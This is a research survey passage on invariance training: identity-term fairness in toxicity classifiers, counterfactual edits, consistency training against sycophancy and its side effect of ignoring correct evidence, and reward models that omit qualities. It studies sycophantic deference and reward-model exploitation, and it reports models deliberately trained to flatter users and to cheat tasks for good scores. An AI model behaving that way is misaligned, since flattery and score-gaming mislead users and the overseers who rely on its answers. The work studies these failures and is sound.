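"Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness" describes toxicity classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments, some with a penalty for changing their output when one identity term replaced another. On short non-toxic comments from another forum, swapping identity terms changed the estimated probability of toxicity by an average of 14 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 points with a strong one. The classifier with the strong penalty rated both "Some people are gay" and "Some people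 are straight" 14% likely to be toxic. Replacing every identity term with a placeholder also made the two ratings equal, but at 61%, so the classifier rated both harmless sentences as probably toxic.

Overall performance, measured by AUC (the chance that a classifier rates a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one), stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But the classifier with the strong penalty missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the ordinary one had caught. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, swapping the group would have changed the right answer. The classifier with the strong penalty also corrected 20 of the ordinary one's mistakes, but in none of these would swapping the group have changed the right answer. The counts are small and rest on one person's reading, but they fit the explanation that the classifier lost comments whose toxicity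 depended on which group they named. The losses Khani and Liang found on toxic comments containing "gay" fit it too. The other 56 missed comments need a different explanation. The ordinary classifier may have caught some of them only because it treated any mention of certain groups as a sign of abuse.

Garg and colleagues also tried a variant that applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, but it didn't prevent such losses. On toxic comments, the average effect of a swap still fell from 24.1 points to 2.9. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the easiest way to satisfy the penalty is to make the lists for different identity words nearly the same. When the researchers applied a strong penalty to non-toxic comments alone, the average similarity of these lists rose from 0.25 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. After that, the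 network could hardly tell the words apart in any comment. A constraint applied only to the examples where it is right can therefore still affect the model's behavior on other examples.

Edited data can cause the opposite mistake, making the model rely too much on identity words and too little on their context. An annotator can often make a sexist post harmless by changing only the gendered word. The two versions then have different labels but are otherwise identical, so that word alone separates the labels. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect on posts that mention gender or identity, some hateful and some not. It compared versions of BERT, another pretrained language model, trained with and without edited data.

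| Test posts | Harmless posts flagged, without edits | Harmless posts flagged, with edits | Harmful posts missed, without edits | Harmful posts missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, social media | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, social media | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, written test cases | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, written test cases | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

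In three of the four tests, the model trained on edited data flagged more harmless posts but missed fewer harmful ones. Some of the change may therefore be only because it had become more likely to flag any post. On the written sexism cases, false alarms rose and misses fell by almost the same amount, so the model was no better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. On the social media posts it was better, because misses fell by more than false alarms rose.

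Comparing types of edit gives clearer evidence about context. Sen and colleagues found that models trained only on edits to gendered or identity words had the highest false-alarm rates on the written test cases. For hate speech, mixing these edits with others, such as added negations, reduced false alarms without lowering overall performance. The variety of edits may also explain the exception in the last row of the table. More than half of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words, and the model trained on them stopped flagging sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims".

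### Rewrites that should keep the label

An overseer can change the unwanted feature instead of the label, as with grey copies of photographs. With text, someone has to imagine how the sentence would have read if that feature had been different. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) show what happens when the person rewriting a text considers only its most likely context.

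In one example, a model should predict whether a product review is helpful, regardless of the reviewer's opinion of the product. Nine in ten reviewers write positively about products they like and negatively about ones they dislike. The rest are sarcastic, and write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about ones they like. Given a positive review, an annotator reasonably guesses that the reviewer liked the product, and writes a negative version with the same helpfulness label. But if the reviewer was sarcastic, they would have written a neutral review had they liked the product, and the annotator never writes that version. The model learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but can still treat neutral ones differently.

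Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing in this way never imposes a stronger invariance than the overseer wanted, but sometimes imposes a weaker one. The model then keeps part of a shortcut it should have lost, which is the reverse of a blind spot. They recommend that annotators consider all the likely contexts, for instance by using suggestions sampled by probability. Their proof covers the invariance that the rewrites impose, and they didn't measure how often real annotators guess wrong.

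A rewrite can also accidentally change something that matters. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) wanted classifiers of medical notes to ignore the caregiver's writing style, because hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain staff. They had a language model rewrite each note in other caregivers' styles. If one doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, the model may mistake this fact about the patients for part of the doctor's style and add an invented blood pressure reading to another patient's note. To reduce this risk, they gave the language model example notes from patients with similar records. Classifiers trained on the rewritten notes were more accurate on data from new settings than classifiers trained with standard invariance methods.

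### When a language model writes the edits or names the words

Writing edits by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared edits by people with edits by ChatGPT and two smaller models, Polyjuice and Flan-T5, as training data for detecting sexism and hate speech. Human edits gave the best results on unfamiliar hate-speech data, and a mixture of human and automated edits did best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came close to the human ones, but the smaller models' edits did poorly, mainly because they often left the text sexist or hateful. For example, Polyjuice changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is still sexist but was labelled harmless in the training data. Such failed edits put sexist text under both labels, which teaches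 the model that sexism is irrelevant to the label.

Newer systems check or direct the edits more closely. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise each edit in response to feedback. *CoBA* (2025) breaks a text into short statements, alters some of them and has a language model write a new text from the result. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, starts from pairs of neighbouring words that predict a label suspiciously well. A language model rewrites the first sentence of each inference example so that the label changes while the suspicious words in the second sentence stay. Those words then appear about equally often under conflicting labels. This constrains the model less than invariance would, because a word that predicts nothing alone can still matter when combined with the first sentence. But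 a correlation score can't show whether a word pair predicts the label by accident or is part of what determines the answer.

Researchers have also begun using language models to choose which words to treat as spurious. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4o read unlabelled training texts and propose patterns that seemed unnecessary for the task, each with a line of code to detect it. They then used a statistical test to keep only the patterns that predicted a label. For natural language inference, these included negation words, which Joshi, Pan and He had used as their example of something a model must not ignore. For toxic comments, they included "idiot" and "stupid" as well as several sets of identity words. For film reviews, the list consisted of words such as "bad", "worst", "superb" and "excellent", so GPT-4o had marked much of the evidence for the reviewer's verdict as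 spurious.

The system also checks each pattern by having a language model rewrite texts to remove it while keeping the label. The pattern stays on the list only if the classifier's prediction then shifts towards the other label. All eight film-review patterns tested failed, because removing them changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the check works. But all ten toxicity patterns passed, and removing the one with "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's estimate of toxicity by 67 points. If a comment is still toxic without the insult, the classifier was relying on the insult too heavily, but the insult was still evidence of toxicity. The check can therefore find words that a classifier depends on without establishing that the classifier should ignore them.

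To see what would happen without the check, the researchers treated the eight film-review patterns as spurious anyway. Most training methods barely changed the classifier's accuracy of 92.1%. The exception was LEACE, a formula that erases a concept from a network's activations, which lowered accuracy to 72.2%. The harm from a mistaken list of words thus depended on how strictly the method enforced it.

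In toxic-comment classification, the results also depended on the method. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the comments into 16 groups, toxic and non-toxic for each of eight identities. Retraining only BERT's last layer, on data in which each pattern appeared equally often with each label, raised accuracy in the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8% but lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. They also tried a method that trains a simple model on the named patterns alone, and trains the main classifier to learn what the simple model doesn't capture. With this method, the list from *UNMASK* made the classifier more accurate on non-toxic comments (by up to 6.1 points) and less accurate on toxic ones (by up to 5.9) for every identity, compared with patterns chosen in three simpler ways. Average accuracy across the 16 groups differed by no more than 0.6 points.

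## Do chat models trained to ignore a user's hints also ignore good evidence?

Users often tell a chat model what they think the answer is. If a user adds "I believe the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, a model that would otherwise have chosen A may choose B. Researchers call this deference sycophancy. They call the user's remark a cue, meaning text in a prompt that points to an answer without giving evidence for it.

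A common response to sycophancy is to declare the user's opinion irrelevant. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance: if two prompts differ only in the preference the user reveals, the answers should mean the same. This is sensible when the user is guessing, but users are sometimes right, and they also pass on corrections, quotations and search results, which can look much like opinions. A model that learns to disregard opinions may disregard these too.

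### Two ways to train a hint away

Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same with and without a cue. It needs no answer key, because the model's own answer to the plain question serves as the target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. The first, which Chua and colleagues had introduced, works on the model's output:

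1. Ask the model the plain question and record its answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a user's stated preference for a wrong option.
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the question with the cue.

The second version works on the network's activations. The plain prompt and the prompt with the cue end in the same words. The researchers run the original model on the plain prompt and record its activations at those shared words. They then train the model to produce the same activations when it reads the prompt with the cue, by minimising the average, over layers l and shared positions t, of

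‖h(cued)ₗₜ − h₀(plain)ₗₜ‖²

where h is an activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the matching one in the original model. The model's answers play no part in this loss. If the model reaches the end of the prompt in the same state as it would have without the cue, the cue has little left to act through.

To check that matching activations would help, the researchers first copied the activations from the plain prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the prompt with the cue. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training achieved part of this gain without copying. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong suggestion.

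| Model | Before training | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The four Gemma models gained 10 to 15 points, and Gemini, which was already resistant, gained at most 3. Accuracy on questions without a cue changed by no more than 2.5 points. Both methods also made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get the model to answer it.

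These are real gains, but neither measure could have shown whether the model also ignored good evidence. One counted how often the model resisted wrong suggestions, and the other used questions with no suggestions. A model that ignored every suggestion from users would have done well on both. Irpan and colleagues warned that the models "might mis-generalize by ignoring too much information".

Newer versions have the same gap. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), every cue in training and testing named a wrong answer, so the results don't show whether the model would also ignore a correct one. The model writes its own answer to the question with the cue, and a frozen copy, which is given only the plain question, scores each word by how likely the copy would have been to write it. Training then moves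 the model towards those scores. Averaged over three models, this lowered the rate of adopting the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while ordinary output matching lowered it to 11.2%.

### Correct hints lose as much influence as wrong ones

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tests what happens when the user's suggested answer is right. The researchers trained two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions with four methods. The first two were output matching and activation matching, described above. The third matches attention, which is how strongly the network draws on each earlier word as it processes a later one. The fourth, rate matching, samples many answers to each question and rewards the model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the cue as without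 it.

A method is selective if it makes the model resist wrong cues while still following correct ones. Gupta and colleagues measured this with two rates. Harmful-cue following is the share of questions the model gets right on its own but changes to a wrong option when a cue suggests that option. Helpful-cue following is the share it gets wrong on its own but right when a cue suggests the correct option. They counted a method as selective if it lowered the first rate by at least 5 points and the second by no more than half as much.

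All four methods made the models resist the kind of cue they were trained on. Output matching and rate matching cut how often Gemma followed harmful cues by at least three quarters, and the other two methods cut it by about half. On Llama, rate matching nearly eliminated the following of harmful cues, and output matching reduced it the least. The methods were less effective against five other kinds of cue, such as a false answer planted earlier in the conversation, and output matching barely changed how often Llama followed those.

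None of the methods selectively reduced harmful-cue following. Across all cue placements, helpful-cue following fell by 1.10 to 1.32 times as much as harmful-cue following on Gemma, and by 1.24 to 1.36 times as much for three of the methods on Llama. Output matching on Llama had a ratio of 3.55, mainly because it barely reduced harmful-cue following, which made the denominator very small.

These ratios compare rates measured on different questions. A model may be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, which would make it easier to sway on the questions used for the helpful rate. A second test avoids this problem by using only questions that the model got wrong by itself. The researchers suggested either the correct option or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far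 less often. Across the four methods, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller than the drop for wrong ones to 7 points larger.

The researchers had not planned either comparison in advance, but they had correctly predicted that every method would make models follow helpful cues less in every training run. There were some partial exceptions. When the cue came after the answer options, where the training had little effect anyway, correct cues mostly lost less influence than wrong ones. After rate matching, Gemma still had a small tendency to follow cues, which favoured correct ones more than before on one of the researchers' scales.

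### Why ignoring the hint wins

All four training objectives reach their minimum when the model ignores the cue, and none includes a term for whether the cue is right. Suppose a model picks C in 30% of its attempts at a question without a hint and in 80% when the user suggests C. Rate matching rewards it for picking C less often, even if C is correct. With output matching, if the model's own answer is B and the user correctly suggests C, the training target is still B, so the model learns to keep its mistake.

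In the training data, 239 of the 1,213 cues named the correct answer. On those 239 questions, Gemma's recorded answer was wrong 144 times and Llama's was wrong 114 times. The other 974 cues were wrong, so ignoring the cue was the best simple rule for most of the data.

A model could in principle be selective by using what it already knows. Suppose there are K options and the user is right with probability r, with any errors spread evenly over the other options. By Bayes' rule, the probability the model should give to option a after the hint is proportional to

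p(a) · r if the hint names a, and p(a) · (1 − r)/(K − 1) otherwise

where p(a) is the probability it gave to a before. Take four options and a user who is right 80% of the time. If a model gives A 40% and B 30%, a hint for B should raise B to about 84%. If it was already 97% sure of A and gave B 1%, the same hint should raise B only to about 11%, and the model should stay with A. This rule follows hints where the model is unsure and resists them where it is sure. Complete invariance is correct only when r = 1/K, that is, when the user does no better than a random guess.

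In the training data, the hints were right 20% of the time, slightly less often than a random guess among four options. So the models learned, correctly for those data, that hints weren't good evidence. Ignoring hints becomes a mistake when users know enough to give more reliable ones.

### Hints in a different place

If training had taught the models to judge a hint, it shouldn't matter much where the hint appears in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues put every hint before the question during training. They then tested hints before the question, just before the answer options, just after them, and at the very end of the prompt.

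Most of the protection disappeared when the cue came after the options. On Llama, three of the methods removed a share of harmful-cue following that was 83 to 87 percentage points smaller when the cue came just after the options than when it came at the front. With the cue at the end of the prompt, activation and attention matching removed less than a tenth of harmful-cue following on both models, and output matching made Llama follow wrong cues more often than before training. The difference remained among cues that the original model had followed about equally often, which suggests that it didn't arise simply because cues near the end were stronger. Among these cues, activation matching on Llama removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them.

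Rate matching on Llama depended much less on position, losing 23 points between the front and the position just after the options. It also seemed to do well on Gemma, mostly because the trained model so often answered D. Gemma gave that answer to 54% of questions without any cue, and a model that answers D regardless of the user's suggestion appears to resist every hint for another letter. Under a stricter count that allowed for this, rate matching removed only 18% of harmful-cue following at the position just after the options, compared with 36% for output matching.

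A model trained this way can therefore ignore a correct suggestion at the start of a prompt and still follow a wrong one at the end.

The training seems to have weakened the influence of cues without replacing the mechanism behind it. Earlier work by the same group had identified a few attention heads, small components of the network, through which cues affect the answer. Resetting these heads to the state they would have had without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training. Resetting randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

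### Targets that take correctness into account

If the problem is that the targets don't depend on whether the cue is right, better targets should help. Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds with output matching. For the first, they used the Bayes formula above to shift each target towards the user's suggestion, as if users were right 80% of the time. For the second, they used the answer key. They kept the model's own answer if it was correct, replaced a wrong answer with the correct one if the cue had named it, and dropped all other questions.

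Neither the Bayes targets nor the answer key trained the models to ignore wrong cues while still following correct ones. On Gemma, both methods preserved more of the model's reliance on correct cues than ordinary output matching did, but they also removed less of its reliance on wrong ones. Correct cues still lost 1.45 times as much influence as wrong ones with the Bayes targets and 1.06 times as much with the answer key, compared with 1.26 times for ordinary output matching. On Llama, neither method clearly reduced reliance on wrong cues.

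The test of the Bayes targets was unfair, however, because they were calculated as if users were right 80% of the time, when users in the data were wrong 80% of the time. Many targets therefore moved towards wrong answers. The answer-key version is the better test, because all of its targets were correct. But about 45% of Gemma's own answers were right, which implies that roughly 450 training questions rewarded it for resisting a wrong cue and only 144 for accepting a correct one. That imbalance may partly explain the failure. Other researchers have trained models on cues that are right half the time, with better results.

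Two further changes to training made resistance to wrong cues depend less on their position, but neither made the models more selective about which cues they ignored. Placing the training cues at all four positions made the models resist wrong cues at the end of the prompt too, though it halved the effect at the front on Llama. Training only on the words of the answer, rather than on the prompt too, made Gemma's resistance depend less on position, but correct cues still lost 1.15 times as much influence as wrong ones.

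The researchers also trained the models on their own answers to the plain questions, with no cues. On Gemma, this alone reduced following of the trained cue two thirds as much as output matching did, but on Llama it increased cue following. Some of what looks like learning to ignore hints may therefore come from training a model on its own answers.

These results come from two small models that answered with a single letter, whereas output matching and rate matching were designed for models that reason in writing first. Gupta and colleagues cite a similar result from Tang and Khanna, who trained two larger reasoning models, with 32 billion parameters each, on targets equivalent to output matching. The trained models agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer.

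### When the model's own answer is the problem

Using a model's own answer as the target also assumes the model behaves well when there is no cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested consistency training on models they had deliberately given a flaw. They made models sycophantic by training them on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. When users later proposed wrong answers, the models tended to confirm those too.

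After consistency training with activation matching, the rate of sycophantic answers was 18.8 percentage points higher on average, and it fell in only 2 of 20 runs. After output matching, the rate was 10.0 points higher on average, but it fell in 7 of 20 runs, so that increase could be due to chance. Both methods greatly reduced a different flaw, in which models had learned to cheat on tasks to get a good score.

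Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to how the models behaved before consistency training. An ordinary chat model usually answers a plain question without flattery, so training it to copy that answer spreads good behaviour. Their flawed models often behaved badly even on the plain prompt, so training spread the flaw. In line with this explanation, they also found that consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama models that had not yet had the usual chat training, and had almost no effect on the versions that had. The risk is therefore greatest for developers who apply consistency training before they have made the model's ordinary answers reliable.

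### From hints to evidence

A bare hint is weak evidence, so a developer might accept a model that ignores even correct hints, but it would be much worse if the model could no longer respond to actual reasons. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured responses to bare hints and to evidence separately, using two-turn conversations. The model first answers a question. If its answer is right, the user names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?", and the researchers count how often the model gives way, which they call unsupported yielding. If its answer is wrong, the user supplies a note with evidence for the correct one, and the researchers count how often the model corrects itself, which they call rational updating. They present the note either as a reference or as something the user thinks.

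The experiments used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, PopQA covers obscure people and places, EX-FEVER has claims to fact-check, and AQuA has algebra problems. For AQuA, the evidence was a person's worked solution.

Before any further training, the models yielded an average of 17% of the time for Qwen3 to 74% for Llama-3.2. They corrected themselves 54% to 64% of the time when the note was presented as a reference. They did so 7 to 15 percentage points less often when the same note was presented as the user's opinion, so they already gave less weight to evidence in the user's own voice.

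Ma and colleagues then trained the models with preference pairs, each consisting of a better and a worse reply to the same prompt. One version used only pairs that trained the model to keep a correct answer under pressure, another used pairs that trained it to accept evidence, and a third combined both kinds. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points.

| Questions | Training | Yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on a note in the user's voice |
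|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
| PopQA | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Resist pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Both | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |

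The worst case was EX-FEVER, where training the model to resist pressure lowered yielding by 32.9 points but updating by 48.9 to 53.7 points. On AQuA, the model became much less likely to correct an algebra mistake when the user presented a worked solution as their own thought. This method differs from consistency training but has a similar flaw. Every pair about pressure favoured keeping the first answer, so a model could satisfy them all by never changing it.

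On PopQA, however, the same training cut yielding by 41.9 points and also made the model more responsive to evidence. Across all models and question sets, resistance training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and at least one measure of updating got worse in 9 of those 12. Those 9 include cases with very small losses. The TruthfulQA test has only 120 questions, so a 3-point drop there may be only a couple of answers.

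Combined training did better. In the worst case, EX-FEVER, it kept most of the reduction in yielding without any loss of updating. But in 7 of the 16 cases it improved one behaviour and worsened the other, as on AQuA, where the model yielded more than before. Qwen3 was the hardest model to improve. It rarely yielded before training, and resistance training made it yield more on all four question sets.

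Ma and colleagues suggest that yielding and updating are hard to separate because they rely on many of the same neurons. In each model, they ranked neurons by their influence on yielding and, separately, on updating. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons appeared in both lists, where chance would produce almost no overlap. For Llama-3.1, the overlap was greatest on EX-FEVER and AQuA, the two question sets with the largest losses, and smallest on PopQA. Some overlap was likely anyway, because the researchers compared both kinds of reply with a conversation that had no second turn, so neurons that respond to any follow-up message could have appeared in both lists.

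They also tried to adjust the behaviours without training, by adding a fixed direction to the model's activations as it answered. The directions for yielding and updating largely overlapped, so the researchers removed the shared part from each. They counted a setting as selective if yielding didn't rise and updating improved with both kinds of note. With the shared part removed, 10 of the 36 settings were selective, up from 5. This is weak evidence that the behaviours can be separated, because they tested it only on TruthfulQA, where many of the improvements were only one or two answers. For Llama-3.1, a gain of 1.5 points was a single answer.

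### Recent commercial models

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked whether larger models show the same link. They added a sentence to multiple-choice questions that attributed an answer to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. In half of the main test, the model had first answered correctly and the sentence named a wrong option. In the other half, the model had first answered incorrectly and the sentence named the correct option.

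Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the answer came from a credible source, such as a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus would therefore score far better than Sonnet on a test of sycophancy alone, even though it resisted credible sources almost as often as it resisted users.

Neither pattern is ideal. If the two halves of the test count equally, a model that accepted every correct answer and rejected every false one would score 50%. Opus scored 27%, so it can have accepted at most 54% of the credible sources' corrections. Sonnet scored 98%, so it must have accepted at least 96% of their false claims. Whether Sonnet was too trusting depends on how often such sources are right outside the test. Textbooks, for example, are rarely wrong about half of what they say.

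Another weakness of the comparison is that the "textbook" was usually just a sentence in the prompt, such as "A standard textbook for this subject gives the answer as C", with no quotation or argument. A model might reasonably treat that as another claim from the user. Shapira and colleagues also tested answers returned by a real call to a lookup tool, and these were especially influential. But most models were influenced nearly as much when a user merely said that the tool had given the answer.

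Two models could also differ because one is more confident in its answers and so harder to sway. The researchers therefore tried to make each model less sycophantic, for instance by instructing it to prioritise truth over the user's approval. The instructions mentioned only the user, but as models adopted the user's answers less often, they also tended to adopt credible sources' answers less often, with a correlation of 0.87 across the commercial models.

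Further tests suggest that much of the models' apparent flattery comes from treating what users say as information. When a user and a credible source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. They also followed a source more often when its stated record was more accurate. A user's false belief swayed them about equally whether they were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The models were therefore already somewhat selective about sources before anyone tried to make them less sycophantic.

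### Shared weights

To find out whether deferring to users and accepting credible evidence depend on the same parts of a network, Shapira and colleagues turned to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely the model's sycophantic answers would become if they set w to zero. To a first approximation, this is the average of

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

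over examples of sycophancy, where ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic answer. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the others to zero, out of several billion.

On new questions with the same wording, Llama gave in to users 37.5% of the time instead of 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4% instead of 51.3%. General abilities stayed about the same, and setting 1,000 randomly chosen similar weights to zero had almost no effect. The models also became less responsive to credible sources, although no such source had appeared in the examples used to choose the weights. The table shows how far a claim moved each model towards the claimed answer, measured in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer.

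| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Correct answer from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Correct answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

On Llama, the intervention reduced the influence of users' wrong answers by 35% but that of reliable sources' correct answers by 53%, so it did more harm than good by this measure. It was more selective on Qwen, where the reductions were 42% for users' wrong answers and 25% for reliable sources' correct ones. The researchers had protected ordinary question answering but not the use of credible sources, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they protected both.

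The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. The new set of 1,000 weights shared 39% of its weights with the original set on Llama and 30% on Qwen. A set chosen for plain factual recall shared about 1%, while a set chosen the original way from fresh examples of sycophancy shared 85% on Llama and 70% on Qwen. Deferring to users and accepting credible evidence therefore rely on many of the same weights in these models, but also on some different ones, which a more careful method might be able to target.

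## What happens when a reward model is told which qualities of an answer do not count?

A reward model is a network that scores answers, usually trained on pairs in which people have marked the better one. Developers then train a second model, such as a chatbot, to write answers that score higher. If a reward model ignores a quality that matters, it makes mistakes on the cases that depend on that quality, as a classifier would. It also changes how the second model behaves, because that model can let the ignored quality get worse without losing any reward.

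### How far an ignored quality can fall

Training usually includes a charge for moving away from the chatbot's starting point. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the ideal result of such training:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to answer y to question x, π is the probability after training, R is the reward, and β sets the size of the charge. If two answers have the same reward, their relative odds don't change. So a quality doesn't decline merely because the reward ignores it. It declines if it competes with something the reward values.

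Suppose a reward model scores answers higher for detail, regardless of accuracy. At the start, 10% of the chatbot's answers are detailed and accurate, 30% detailed and inaccurate, 50% brief and accurate, and 10% brief and inaccurate, so 60% are accurate. If training makes each detailed answer nine times as likely relative to the brief ones, accuracy falls to 33%. If detail and accuracy had been unrelated at the start, accuracy would have stayed at 60%.

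The damage can be much worse without a penalty for drifting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a machine whose reward includes only some of the attributes people care about. They assume that people want more of every attribute, that resources are limited, and that the machine maximizes its reward. Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100.

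Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and two other attributes start at 6 each, for a total of 18, and no value can fall below zero. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement may first raise the total to 20, with all four values at 5. But it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

The loss is limited here because the neglected values stop at zero. The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Let U(s) be people's utility in state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 represent the limit on resources. Suppose that, for every number u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a closed and bounded set. Take any continuous reward that omits an attribute and rises with each one it includes. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing this reward eventually brings utility down to u or lower, however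 low u is. If any of those sets is not closed and bounded, at least one incomplete reward can avoid this.

Roughly, the condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this, because each further gain in a rewarded attribute adds less value, while the resources it takes from the other attributes become more valuable.

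Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the outcome in the theorem. If the machine leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, then with a suitable reward, every increase in reward is a real gain. People can also keep updating the reward, but this isn't enough if the machine might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. Updating works if the machine sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as necessary to increase the rewarded ones, changes the world slowly between updates, and always has a reward that includes the attributes people currently care about most. Updating the reward while also keeping the omitted attributes unchanged leads to the best possible state. In practice, it is hard to stop a machine from affecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes, and people must judge well which attributes are relevant at every update.

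A chatbot's training doesn't fit the theorem exactly, because the penalty for drifting from the original model stops the chatbot from pursuing reward without limit. But the penalty applies to every change in its answers, good or bad, so it slows the loss of an ignored quality but doesn't specifically protect that quality.

### Listing what matters

Instead of naming what a reward model should ignore, an overseer can list what should count and train it to ignore the rest. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have a language model make the list. They start from questions with two answers each, one of which is marked as better, and build new pairs in three steps:

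1. The language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that should decide between answers, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites the worse answer to improve one listed quality, or the better answer to spoil one. The original and the rewrite form a new pair with a known winner.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie.

They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and add them to the original data. For a tied pair, the loss is

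−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ converts it into a probability that the first answer is better. The loss is smallest when Δ is zero. Since neither answer addresses the new question, the reward model learns that whatever else separates them, such as length or formatting, shouldn't affect the score. Nobody has to name these features.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. RRM is an earlier augmentation method, and all three reward models started from Gemma-2-9B.

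| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Listed qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

The new method also ranked answers more accurately under 21 of 23 kinds of change that should not alter their meaning, such as paraphrasing. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the list and the rewrites, the method averaged 85.2% on RewardBench, still better than RRM. On difficult chat, however, this version scored 68.8%, compared with 72.0% for RRM.

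The theory behind the method assumes that an answer's true quality depends only on the qualities designated as relevant, so it doesn't protect against an incomplete list. If the list leaves out warnings about drug interactions, the reward model won't learn to value them from the rewritten pairs, though it can still learn to from the original human comparisons. The tie labels can also be wrong, since an answer with instructions for building a weapon is worse than a harmless one, whatever the question. The large gain on safety suggests that such mistakes did little harm overall.

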